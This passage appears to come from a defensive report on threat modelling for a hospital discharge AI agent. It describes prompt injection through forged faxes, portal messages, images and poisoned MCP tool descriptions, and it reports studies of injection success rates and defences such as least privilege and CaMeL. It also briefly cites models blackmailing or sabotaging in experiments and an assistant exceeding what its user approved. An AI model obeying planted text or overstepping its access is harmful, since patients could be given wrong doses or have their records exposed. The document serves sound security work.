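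MITRE and MDIC give four ways to deal with a threat: eliminate it, mitigate it, accept it or transfer it. Removing the discharge agent's messaging tool eliminates one route for exporting data. Limiting the agent's account to the patient being discharged mitigates the threat. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends a check before each retrieval to limit access in this way, because connections to the EHR typically grant much broader access than a task needs. A contract can transfer the cost of a supplier's failure, but the patient still suffers the harm.

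Limits on access protect some assets much better than others. Kearns divided his application's work among several agents, each with only the data and tools it needed, and added filters. Attacks aimed outside the report task, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before these changes and 3 after. Attacks that used free-text clinical fields to change the diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before and 22 after. These attacks kept working because an agent that writes reports needs no extra access to write a false one. Kearns used five small, cheap models and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results, so the exact rates may not carry over to other products, but the explanation probably does.

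Kearns proposes a control for this but did not test it. After the model has finished, ordinary software would copy clinical values from trusted sources into the report, so injected text could not change them. In the discharge example, the EHR could display the latest kidney result beside the draft order without passing it through the model.

A named person has to accept or refuse whatever risk remains. The Council wants hospitals to set the criteria for accepting it and make the threat model's findings part of the decision to go live.

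The table below is a compact threat model for the discharge agent. It assumes that the hospital has given the agent a messaging tool and that portal messages enter the chart.

| Adversary | Path | Asset and consequence | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or relative using the portal | A message enters the chart; the agent saves a false claim to memory | Record integrity: wrong drug or dose, perhaps months later | Label text written by patients; require staff approval before saving it | A believable false history, which could also fool a person |
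| Outside sender seeking data | A forged fax leads the agent to use its messaging tool | Confidentiality: a chart leaves the hospital | Remove the tool or allow only hospital addresses | Another outgoing channel that nobody listed |
| Outside sender seeking to alter care | A forged fax changes a draft order, which the physician signs | Record integrity: a bleed or a clot, possibly fatal | Confirm outside advice with the practice; show current results beside the draft | A false statement that nothing in the chart contradicts |
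| User of a staff account | The user asks the agent for a chart their own login cannot open | Confidentiality: exposure of other patients | Apply the user's own permissions; limit each task to one patient | Misuse of access the user legitimately has |
| Supplier, or an intruder in its systems | An update changes the model or a tool | Any asset, for every patient | Fix the versions in use; test updates first; keep a way to switch the agent off | Changes the supplier makes without notice |
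| None: an honest but outdated letter | Old advice changes a draft order, which the physician signs | Record integrity: a bleed or a clot, possibly fatal | Show the letter's date and current results beside the draft | Old information with no newer result to contradict it |

The team can answer Shostack's last question by checking the table against the diagram. Every flow that crosses a trust boundary should appear in at least one row. This table is unfinished by that test because no row covers a person who edits the guideline library. The team has to repeat the check whenever the agent gains a tool or a task.

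### The Council's attack-surface analysis

A hospital with several AI products can use the Council's guide to decide where to begin. In the guide, published in April 2026, the Council asks hospitals to map threats at four points where AI is involved in clinical work.

If an agent is connected to the EHR, an attacker might manipulate the model into releasing patient data, or a user might reach records through it that they could not open directly. In clinical decision support, the Council warns of poisoned models that change treatment recommendations and of inputs designed to cause a misdiagnosis. With patient-facing chatbots, the main concern is that someone could manipulate the system into revealing protected information. Ambient documentation software, which turns recorded consultations into notes, can leak sensitive conversations and could follow a command spoken by someone in the room.

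The discharge agent falls under more than one of these headings because it connects to the EHR and its dose proposal is a form of decision support. It may also read notes that an ambient system wrote, so words spoken in a consulting room could reach the agent days later in the chart. This could happen even if the hospital bought the two products from different suppliers and assessed them separately. The Council's list is organised by type of product, so a hospital has to map its own data flows to find such paths. The list also leaves out faxed documents and the agent's memory.

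### The agent as an insider

For agents, the Council adds the step of treating them as "a new category of insider". Each agent should have its own identity, with documented abilities and limits. The hospital should guard the agent's credentials as strictly as those of a privileged service account, record its normal behaviour, and watch for unexpected data access or attempts to gain more privileges. The Council considers an agent with excessive EHR permissions equivalent to a compromised insider.

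In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo to the US government, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent can meet official definitions of insider risk whether or not it intends anything. These definitions require authorised access and a harmful act, which the insider may commit "wittingly or unwittingly". The memo concludes that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff.

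The comparison works well for access and monitoring. Hospitals already know how to give an employee a limited account and check which charts that employee opened, and agents need the same treatment. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examines medical agents that open protected health information without revealing it in their answers. Five of its nine tasks required only clinical data, so the agent had no need to look up identifying information. A reviewer who read only the answers would miss such a lookup, but an access log could show it.

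The comparison with insiders is weaker for causes. Insider programmes also vet people and look for signs that someone is heading towards a harmful act. When an agent exports a chart because of a forged letter, there was no grievance to detect beforehand, and the agent may handle the next discharge correctly. Forged letters fool people too, though perhaps less easily. Two of Kearns's attacks, worded as physicians' notes, succeeded against all five models, before and after the redesign. Records of normal behaviour may not help either. A chart export may be unusual, but an agent can write the wrong dose using the same tools in the same order as on any other day.

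Pistillo and colleagues would object that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could have something like a motive. They cite experiments in which models committed blackmail or sabotage, though they caution that models may not behave this way in real use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly during testing but differently once deployed, and concludes that no test before deployment can detect one. That conclusion follows from the definition and doesn't show how common such agents are. The survey also concedes that activity logs cannot reveal a hidden trigger planted during training until something sets it off.

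Hospitals should therefore apply insider rules to the agent's account but list whoever forged the letter as the adversary. If the threat model listed only the agent, the hospital would focus on the agent's behaviour and might not examine the fax line.

### An outdated but honest note

Some harm occurs without an adversary. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. It had completed its user's task in a way the user never explicitly approved.

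A harder case for the discharge agent would be a genuine but outdated letter. Suppose the family doctor wrote in spring, advising that the patient stay on the full dose of her anticoagulant. The advice was good then, but her kidneys have since got worse. The agent treats the letter as current and leaves the dose unchanged, the physician signs, and she bleeds. A forged letter with the same advice could have caused the same harm.

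There is a good argument for leaving the honest letter out of the threat model. Clinical safety teams already deal with outdated information, and a model that included every possible mistake would be too long to use. The two letters also differ in likelihood, and the hospital can use past charts to estimate only how likely the honest one is.

Microsoft, however, includes accidents in threat modelling for AI, and the honest letter belongs in this model because including it helps the team choose controls. Calling the practice to confirm that it sent the letter would expose the forgery but not the outdated advice in the honest letter. Displaying the current kidney result beside the draft order could expose both. The team still needs the call, because a careful forger would invent something the chart could not disprove, such as a past reaction to a drug.

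A workable rule is to include an honest error if an adversary could use the same path to damage the same asset. The outdated letter qualifies, so it has its own row in the table, with no adversary listed. A physician's misreading of a correct draft does not, so it belongs in the clinical safety assessment.

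## Documents as a route of attack

A forged letter can redirect the discharge agent because it reaches the language model in the same form as the hospital's own instructions.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If someone types a database command into the surname field of a well-built registration form, the database searches for a patient with that surname and does not run the command. Applications built on language models instead put the developer's instructions and other people's data into a single context "without a reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary", according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

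Developers can mark the boundary with a label, such as a statement that the next passage comes from outside and contains no instructions. They can also train a model to give the operator's text more weight than a document's. Both measures help, but the label is only more text, and training reduces the chance that the model will follow instructions in a document without eliminating it.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes an indirect injection as involving a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source, and text the attacker puts there influences the agent even though the attacker has no authority to direct it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the attacker never needs access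 to the conversation between the user and the agent. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will find it, so a hospital cannot solve the problem by controlling who logs in.

Hospitals cannot safely tell an agent to ignore every request in a document, because clinical documents are supposed to influence what it does. An office assistant could ignore every request in an incoming email and still summarise it well. But a genuine referral letter may ask the ward to stop a drug before surgery, and a discharge agent that ignored the request would be dangerous.

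### From the fax machine to the draft order

Suppose an outsider wants the woman with pneumonia to stay on the full dose of her anticoagulant. The outsider faxes a letter made to look like it came from her family doctor's practice, with a passage arguing for the full dose. A clerk scans it, software converts the scan to text, and the letter goes into her chart.

The next day her physician asks the agent to prepare the discharge. The agent calls its search tool, which returns the letter along with other documents, and the control software adds everything to the history that the model receives. When the model works out the dose, that history contains the kidney results, the hospital's guideline and the planted passage. If the model follows the passage over the other two, it drafts an order for the full dose and may cite the letter as its reason. The EHR accepts the draft because the agent's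 account is allowed to write drafts, and the physician sees a plausible order.

An attack that exports the chart follows the same path as the dose attack until the model chooses its next step. It then depends on which tools the agent has, while the dose attack needs no unusual tool.

For either attack to work, the agent has to retrieve the planted text, and the text has to outweigh everything else in the history. Many experiments start with the text already in the model's context, so, as *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out, they show what happens after retrieval but not whether the agent would retrieve the text. This gap matters little for a referral letter that the discharge agent always opens, but more for one altered page in a library of several thousand guidelines.

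### How outside text gets into the chart

The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers indirect injection "particularly dangerous in healthcare" because clinical work routinely involves material that the hospital does not control, such as faxes, outside records and portal messages. It says patients' intake forms and clinical notes can also carry injected instructions. The table lists the other routes that matter for an agent.

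| Route | Who could plant text | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fax or outside record | Someone posing as another provider, or an intruder at a real one | A clerk files it, or an interface imports it, and the agent opens it with the chart |
| Portal message or intake form | The patient, or anyone with the patient's password | It joins the chart, sometimes beside staff notes |
| Free-text field | Staff, or someone using a staff account | The agent reads it as part of the hospital's own record |
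| Retrieved guideline | Anyone who can edit the library or the source it copies | A search returns the altered passage |
| Image | An outside imaging centre, or anyone who handles the file | A model that accepts images also reads words inside them |
| Speech | Anyone in the consulting room | Transcription software turns it into a note |

Copying can also obscure where text came from. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) notes that clinicians often copy progress notes from earlier notes and other systems. If a resident pastes a sentence from a patient's portal message into a ward note, it looks like the resident's own assessment, and any label reading "written by the patient" is lost.

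The ambient systems that hospitals have begun to use turn speech into referral letters and record updates as well as notes, according to *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Something said in one clinic could therefore reach another hospital in a letter from a genuine doctor. This route is plausible, but the experiments below cover only text and images.

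### Experiments with medical images and advice

Hospitals regularly receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on a disc. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when such an image contains words. They asked four models to describe images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three patients each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report the organ as healthy, either in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image shown just before.

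The models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions without the instruction and 57% to 92% with it. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 22% to 89%. Tiny or faint lettering, which a radiologist could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer did not solve the problem. Adding an instruction to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack success rate fell from 65% to 28%.

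The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but all four models date from 2024 and have had several generations of successors, so the exact percentages are out of date. Any model that can read text in an image can still be attacked this way.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), another peer-reviewed study, simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. It tested three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) in 12 scenarios, from ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation, while others supplied invented studies or guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an attack, compared with 4 of 108 without one. Two turns later, they were still giving it in 75 of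 the 108 attacked conversations.

In October 2025, the team tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Fifteen runs of one scenario cannot establish how often the attack succeeds across medical advice in general, but they show that the vulnerability was not limited to small, cheap models at the time.

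In this study, the researchers put the injected text in the patient's own message to simulate malicious browser software that rewrites a message before it reaches the model. Such software is a real threat to a patient-facing chatbot. But a model has more reason to follow instructions from its user than instructions in a letter, so a hospital should not apply the 94% success rate to incoming documents.

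### MPIB and the position of the planted text

*MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), can be used to compare attacks placed in a user's question with attacks placed in a document presented as a search result. It contains 9,697 test items built from existing collections of medical questions. Most are harmless or borderline questions, which show whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. Of the total, 1,226 are attacks, with 644 in questions and 582 in documents. The poisoned documents exaggerate evidence, hide contraindications, alter doses or pose as urgent hospital policy. Two physicians rated a sample of generated passages 4.2 out of 5 for plausibility.

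In the main experiment, the researchers ran 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks on each of 13 openly available models, most of them several generations old. A judge model scored each answer for clinical harm from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). Without a defence, direct attacks produced answers scored 3 or higher in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 64% for poisoned documents. The harm from documents was more often moderate, with 53% to 92% of answers scoring at least 2.

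In July 2026, the researchers added two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of their answers to poisoned documents scored 3 or higher, but 41% of GPT-5.5's and 55% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scored at least 2. The judge classed about 80% of each model's answers as refusals, so many must have counted as both a refusal and a moderate harm. Refusing to help can harm a patient, but a hospital would need to read those answers before deciding what the figures mean.

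The measured harm rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. For direct attacks on one large Qwen model, the main judge rated 60% of the answers it scored as seriously harmful, while two alternative judges rated none that way. The main judge also returned unusable output for 27% of all the attack answers it scored, and the researchers counted these as worst-case harm. They advise against taking the absolute rates literally. The finding that poisoned documents cause a larger share of moderate harm held up better when they changed the judge's instructions and the way they counted unusable output.

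MPIB also assumes that the search has already returned the poisoned document. In a side test, three search programs ranked it among their top three results, but from only ten documents. None of these models could call a tool or write to a record.

### Kearns's attacks on a medical report generator

In a study published in June 2026 and revised in November, Kearns attacked a complete application that writes hospital reports, then redesigned it and attacked it again. For suspected Covid-19, the application also finds similar chest X-rays and runs Covid-Net, an image classifier that estimates the probability of infection. The study used synthetic patients and X-rays from a research dataset.

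Kearns used three small models from OpenAI (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini), one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and one from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5). Each model produced 40 ordinary reports and 40 Covid-19 reports under each design, for a total of 800.

The threat model had three routes of attack. A logged-in user could alter a request on its way to the server, and someone could write in the record's free-text fields or plant text in the data attached to the X-rays that the search returned. Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each route and ran each attack once per model, which gave 300 trials against the original design. The redesign assembles the model's input on the server, which removed the first route and left 200 trials. An attack succeeded if it moved the report away from the correct version in the direction the attacker wanted.

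The redesign splits the work among four agents. One plans the steps for a report without seeing patient data, one fetches the patient's records, one handles the X-rays, and one writes the report. None of them keeps conversation history between requests. A policy file lists the tools each agent may call, and software blocks all others. A screening program examines the request and the record's text fields before any model receives them, and a final check looks for unauthorised tool calls.

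| Attacks | Trials per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All through poisoned retrieval | 100 | 31% | 10% |
| All through record fields | 100 | 42% | 25% |
| Aimed outside the report task, both routes | 120 | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Changing the diagnosis through retrieval | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Changing the diagnosis through record fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last three rows divide the same 200 trials by the attacker's goal. The redesign stopped nearly all attacks outside the report task, which tried to disclose data, misuse tools or replace the report with other text. Seven of these attacks disclosed patient records under the original design, and none did after the redesign. The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%.

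Seven of 25 tool-misuse attacks succeeded against the original and none against the redesign. In six of those seven cases, the model in the redesign still attempted the planted tool call, but the policy file blocked it. The redesign worked by restricting what the model could do, not by making it harder to mislead.

Least privilege cannot prevent an attacker from causing a false diagnosis, because the agent has to read clinical notes and state a diagnosis, and the attack requires only those two abilities. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result or its probability. The discharge agent has the same weakness, because it cannot do its job without the ability to propose doses.

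The planted text changed the diagnosis less often when it came through retrieval. Kearns suggests this is because another agent reduced the retrieved text to structured results before the report-writing agent received it, while the free-text fields went to that agent directly. He did not log what each agent did with the text, so this is a guess. If it is right, a hospital could gain some protection by converting outside documents to fixed fields before the agent uses them. But one retrieved note that claimed a verified override by radiology still worked on four of the five models.

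#### The proposal to bypass the model

In both designs, the Covid-Net probability passed through the language model before reaching the report, so planted text could change it. Kearns proposes that ordinary software should write such values into the report after the model has finished, replacing whatever the model put there. A second check would compare the model's sentences about the diagnosis with the tool's results and flag any disagreement for a person to review, such as a summary that calls the patient negative beside a probability of 90%.

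The idea is sound for values that come from a laboratory system or measuring instrument, but much weaker for facts recorded only in prose. For example, software has no trusted source for a rash that the discharge patient's family doctor remembers from years ago.

#### How far the results carry

Kearns compared a design that had all the controls with one he knew to be insecure, so the study cannot show which control stopped the attacks. According to the logs, screening and the policy file each stopped at most six of the 43 attacks that succeeded before the redesign and failed after it. The other 31 may have failed because of any of the remaining controls, or by chance, since he ran each scenario only once per model. Five attacks succeeded only against the redesign.

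A single researcher wrote the attacks, built the detector and scored the results, knowing which design had produced each report. He also sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes, and did not test attacks adapted to the defence. All five models received the same 20 scenarios per route, so the trials are not independent. When he compared scenarios instead of trials, both reductions remained statistically significant, though less clearly for record fields (p = 0.039) than for retrieval (p = 0.002). The 73.3% figure warrants particular caution because its 30 trials come from only six scenarios.

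### A forged physician's note with no command in it

The two physicians' notes that defeated every model in Kearns's study contained an instruction to report a particular probability. An attacker can also omit such an instruction. Suppose an attacker forges a note in the discharge patient's chart, under a specialist's name, stating that the anticoagulant team has reviewed her case and supports the full dose. The note gives no order, doesn't mention an AI system, and reads like an ordinary clinical note.

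Whether the forged note counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, defines prompt injection as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. The forged note does not meet this definition because the model treats it as data. Sakib and colleagues use a wider definition that covers any text an attacker inserts to change the output, whether it instructs or persuades. A vendor who reports a low rate of successful injections may have tested only inserted instructions, so a hospital should ask which definition the vendor used.

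A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not follow a planted command, but the forged note would still mislead it, just as it might mislead a new resident. Better separation therefore protects only against commands. To guard against forged claims, the hospital has to check where a note came from and whether the patient's findings support it.

An honest specialist could also have written the same false note by confusing two patients, and investigators can only tell that mistake from an attack by tracing who wrote the note.

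If the agent proposes the wrong dose from a chart that contains no false statement, the cause is model error or the way the software assembled the agent's input. The Council lists hallucination (fluent but false output) as a separate risk from injection and warns that it can appear unpredictably in any answer. Investigators can remove the suspect note and run the task again several times. If the wrong dose keeps appearing, the note probably did not cause it.

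Good experiments include this comparison. The 4 unsafe recommendations in 108 conversations without an attack were model errors, and so were the 17% to 41% of lesions that the image models missed before anyone added text. Without those controls, the researchers would have attributed these errors to injection.

### Screening incoming text

The obvious defence is to inspect documents before the model reads them. Kearns's screening program shows how this can work. It converts the text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and calculates a risk score:

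risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords, with a maximum of 1

Similarity measures how closely the text matches the nearest of 55 known injection phrases. Anomaly measures how far the text lies from a set of harmless examples, and the keyword term adds at most 0.6 for suspicious words. The program rejects text that scores 0.70 or more. It lets through text that scores between 0.40 and 0.70 but logs it.

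The screening tool rejected none of the legitimate requests in the accuracy test, but it caught only 2 of the 20 attacks through record fields. Both used stock phrases for overriding earlier instructions. Attacks that split words into pieces or were worded as clinical notes got past it. Kearns had not applied the tool to retrieved text, and he concludes that outside text should be screened wherever it enters the model's input, with screening as one layer among several.

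Stronger detectors have trouble with the same kind of text. Sakib and colleagues tested seven existing defences on 591 medical exam questions, each with a planted passage that argued for a wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks gave the model instructions, and the other six used persuasion. The tests covered single models and teams of models that discuss a case before answering. Without a defence, the attacks changed 22% to 61% of the answers that had been correct. Discussion did not reliably help, since every model in the team had read the same planted passage.

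In one of these teams, the best existing defence for each attack stopped both kinds of instruction completely, but a note that attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another. PromptArmor, the strongest existing defence on the exam questions, flagged none of MPIB's poisoned documents because it looks for instructions, and those documents contain claims.

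Screening can also cause harm. One of the defences in MPIB rewrites the user's question to remove hostile instructions. Lee, Jang and Choi found 14 cases in which a small Llama model answered safely without this defence but harmfully with it, because the rewriting removed the patient's details and kept the attacker's request. Similarly, a filter that deleted every recommendation from referral letters would remove information the discharge agent needs.

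### Checking claims against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues found that models that had followed a planted passage rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when given the passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. They built a defence on this observation.

A small model first sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If so, a further step tests every judgment against the findings alone, so that a planted claim cannot serve as evidence for itself. The software removes the judgments that fail, and the original system answers again. Attack success on the exam questions fell to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy on untouched records changed by less than one percentage point.

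For the discharge agent, such a check would compare the forged specialist's note with the kidney results and the dosing guideline, and might well catch the forgery. But the experiment used exam questions, which are short and contain most of what a reader needs, while a real chart is spread over many notes and leaves things out. An attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. Patients can sometimes see the agent's answers by reading the resulting notes through the portal, though a stranger who sends a fax usually cannot.

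The check also discards good advice that the model cannot confirm. On the hardest questions, the system answered 37% correctly without help and 83% with a true note that pointed to the right answer. With the check on, it answered only 52% correctly with the same note. A hospital could limit this loss by sending rejected judgments to the physician instead of deleting them. However, the researchers did not test this, and a physician who receives many rejected judgments may stop reading them.

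The defence assumes that the findings in a document are accurate. If the forged letter contains an invented kidney result instead of an invented opinion, the check will treat that number as evidence and may approve the wrong dose. Sakib and colleagues exclude such changes from their method's scope and recommend checking the value at its source. For the discharge patient, that means taking kidney results directly from the laboratory system and never from a letter.

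## Tools as a route of attack

Taking kidney results straight from the laboratory system protects the numbers the agent reads, but it doesn't limit what the agent can request. If planted text leads the discharge agent to request another patient's chart, the software between the model and the EHR determines whether the agent gets it.

### From request to execution

When the discharge agent needs kidney results, the model writes a request that names the laboratory search tool and gives the patient's number. The control software checks that the tool exists and that the request is correctly formatted. It then attaches the agent's credential, a key or token that identifies its account, and sends the request to the EHR. The EHR confirms which account is calling (authentication) and checks whether that account may run this search (authorisation). If so, it runs the search and returns the results.

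Liu and colleagues built PhysicianBench's tools on FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. The agents sent GET requests to read the record and POST requests to create entries such as medication orders. Software can therefore distinguish reads from writes before the requests are carried out.

A hospital can check the request at several points. The control software can refuse any tool that is not on a list, as Kearns's policy file did. A gateway between the agent and the EHR can compare the patient number in the request with that of the patient being discharged. The EHR can apply its own rules to the account. A check in the EHR is the hardest to avoid, because it also applies to an intruder who has copied the credential and bypasses the agent. But the EHR may be able to identify only the account making the request, and not the discharge the agent is working on. In that case the gateway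 has to enforce the one-patient limit, and the hospital has to block every other path from the agent to the EHR.

Writing "never open another patient's chart" in the agent's instructions would be easier, but the rule would only be more text in the model's input, competing with the forged letter. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues for enforcing such rules outside the model. It uses the 1970s idea of a reference monitor, a check that runs on every access, that an attacker cannot alter, and that is small enough to verify. A sentence in the agent's instructions meets none of these conditions, since its effect depends on a large model that the attacker's text also influences.

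Repeated attempts make an attack on an AI agent more likely to succeed, whereas a correctly written rule in the EHR returns the same result every time. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Four faults in an agent's access

| Fault | Meaning | Main remedy |
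|---|---|---|
| Excessive permission | The agent's account can do more than its task requires | Remove the extra access |
| Confused deputy | Someone who lacks a permission gets the agent to use its own | Check who is asking and for what task |
| Stolen credential | An intruder copies the agent's key and calls the EHR directly | Keep keys away from the agent and make them expire quickly |
| Malicious or altered tool | A tool does something the hospital did not approve | Approve each tool and version, and check for changes |

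Excessive permission can exist for years without causing harm, but it makes the other three faults more damaging. An intruder with a stolen credential does not need the agent, unlike one exploiting a confused deputy, so the model's instructions and training cannot help.

Real attacks often combine these faults. In the main example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. The agencies call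 this a confused deputy, but the attack also depended on a compromised tool and excessive permissions.

A hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose the discharge agent books patients' transport home through an outside company's tool, and the agent's account can open every chart. The transport company has no access to the EHR, but its tool's replies enter the model's input. An intruder breaks into the company and doctors a reply, which leads the agent to open a local politician's chart and put details from it in the next booking. The access looks routine in the EHR log because the discharge account opens charts all day.

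The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to limit it to the permissions of whoever made the request. This would stop a clerk from using the agent to read a colleague's chart. It might not stop the intruder, because the agent is working for a physician who may be allowed to open the politician's chart. So the hospital also has to restrict each request to the patient being discharged. A booking form with fixed fields for name, address and time would leave little room for clinical details.

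### Connections through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and the agent's software requests a list of them. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the inputs the tool accepts.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three places where a hostile server can insert text that reaches the model: the tool's description, the descriptions in its schema, and its replies. Agent frameworks copy all three into the model's input word for word, without validating them. The model reads a tool's description while planning, so a tool can influence the agent without running.

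Some misleading tool descriptions contain hidden instructions, an attack known as tool poisoning. Others only promote the tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a catalogue of attacks and defences, gives the example of a tool described as "most accurate" so that the agent prefers it to a safer one. A hostile tool can also imitate the name and description of a trusted one. The six agencies note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format without persuasive language.

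A tool can also change after the hospital approves it. In what *MCP-DPT* calls a "rug pull", the tool behaves well until it is part of normal work, and then its owner changes the description or the code. The July 2026 revision of MCP lets an agent's software keep a copy of the tool list for a period set by the server, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026). Servers could already send notices when the list changed. These features keep the list current, but they do not show that anyone at the hospital approved the new version. For that, the hospital needs its own copy of the approved definitions and software that blocks any tool whose definition no longer matches.

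Even that comparison would miss new code if the description stayed the same. The server can also have ordinary software flaws, such as mishandled passwords (*Securing the AI Agent*, 2026).

Servers that connect agents to clinical data can also give access to more than anyone reviewed. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (2025) describes an agent that reaches patient records through an open-source MCP server for FHIR. A settings file holds the server's address and access credentials, which let the agent work with any type of record that follows the standard and discover further types as it runs. This flexibility is convenient for a research prototype, but a hospital committee that approved the connection for medication lists might also have opened up clinical notes without realising it. The hospital should therefore limit the credential's permissions in the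 EHR, so that adding tools cannot widen the agent's access.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves security limits to whoever builds the connection. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to MCP's own specification, the protocol cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety. The article also lists weaknesses that the US National Security Agency (NSA) found in practice, including weak access controls, poor approval processes and limited audit logs. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes gaps that organisations must address before using MCP in security-critical settings. If a vendor states that its product "supports MCP", the hospital therefore knows only that the product can connect to other systems, not what it can do once connected.

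### Limits on identity and access

Each agent needs its own identity. The six agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a registry, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not listed. If the discharge agent misbehaves, the hospital can shut it off without disabling the scheduling agent, and the logs show which agent opened a chart.

Credentials should expire quickly. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends issuing them only when needed, where the technology allows, particularly for the EHR, imaging and laboratory systems. If an agent's key expires when it finishes processing a patient's discharge, someone who finds the key in a file the next day can't use it, but someone could still misuse the agent during the discharge.

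Access should cover one patient and one task, with separate permissions for reading and writing. For example, the Council says an agent authorised to look up a medication list should not hold credentials that let it change orders. With FHIR, a gateway can make an agent read-only by allowing only GET requests, but the discharge agent has to create draft orders. A FHIR medication order has a status field, with values such as "draft" and "active". The check therefore has to read the status in the request and reject any order from this agent that is not a draft.

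The hospital should also repeat the authorisation check at every tool call. The agencies describe a customer support agent that received broad access at start-up and kept relying on that initial authorisation after an attacker compromised one of its components. On a ward, the facts that justify a permission can change within an hour, for example if the physician cancels the discharge or hands the patient to another team.

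Finally, the Council says agents must not be able to expand their own access, either directly or through another agent. If the discharge agent cannot open psychiatric notes but can get them from a records agent, the limit has no effect.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

These limits define what an agent may do, but an attacker's text can still influence which permitted action it takes. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) prevents much of this by dividing the work between two models.

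For the discharge, a planning model would receive the physician's request and the tool descriptions but none of the documents. It would write a short program to fetch the letter, the kidney results and the guideline, then draft the summary and the order. A second, quarantined model with no tools would read the letter and extract the medication list. Ordinary software would run the program and track where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it could apply a rule, such as refusing to send private data to someone who isn't authorized to read it. If the letter contained an instruction to export the chart, the instruction would have no effect, because the program has no such step.

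Untrusted text can still affect the result. Suppose the program proposes a lower dose if kidney function is below a threshold. If it takes the kidney function value from the letter, a forged value selects the wrong branch, and the program proposes the wrong dose even though it runs as planned. The planning model also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so CaMeL does not protect against a poisoned MCP description.

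Another weakness appears when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never acted on the instruction, but it included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

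### Measured security and lost usefulness

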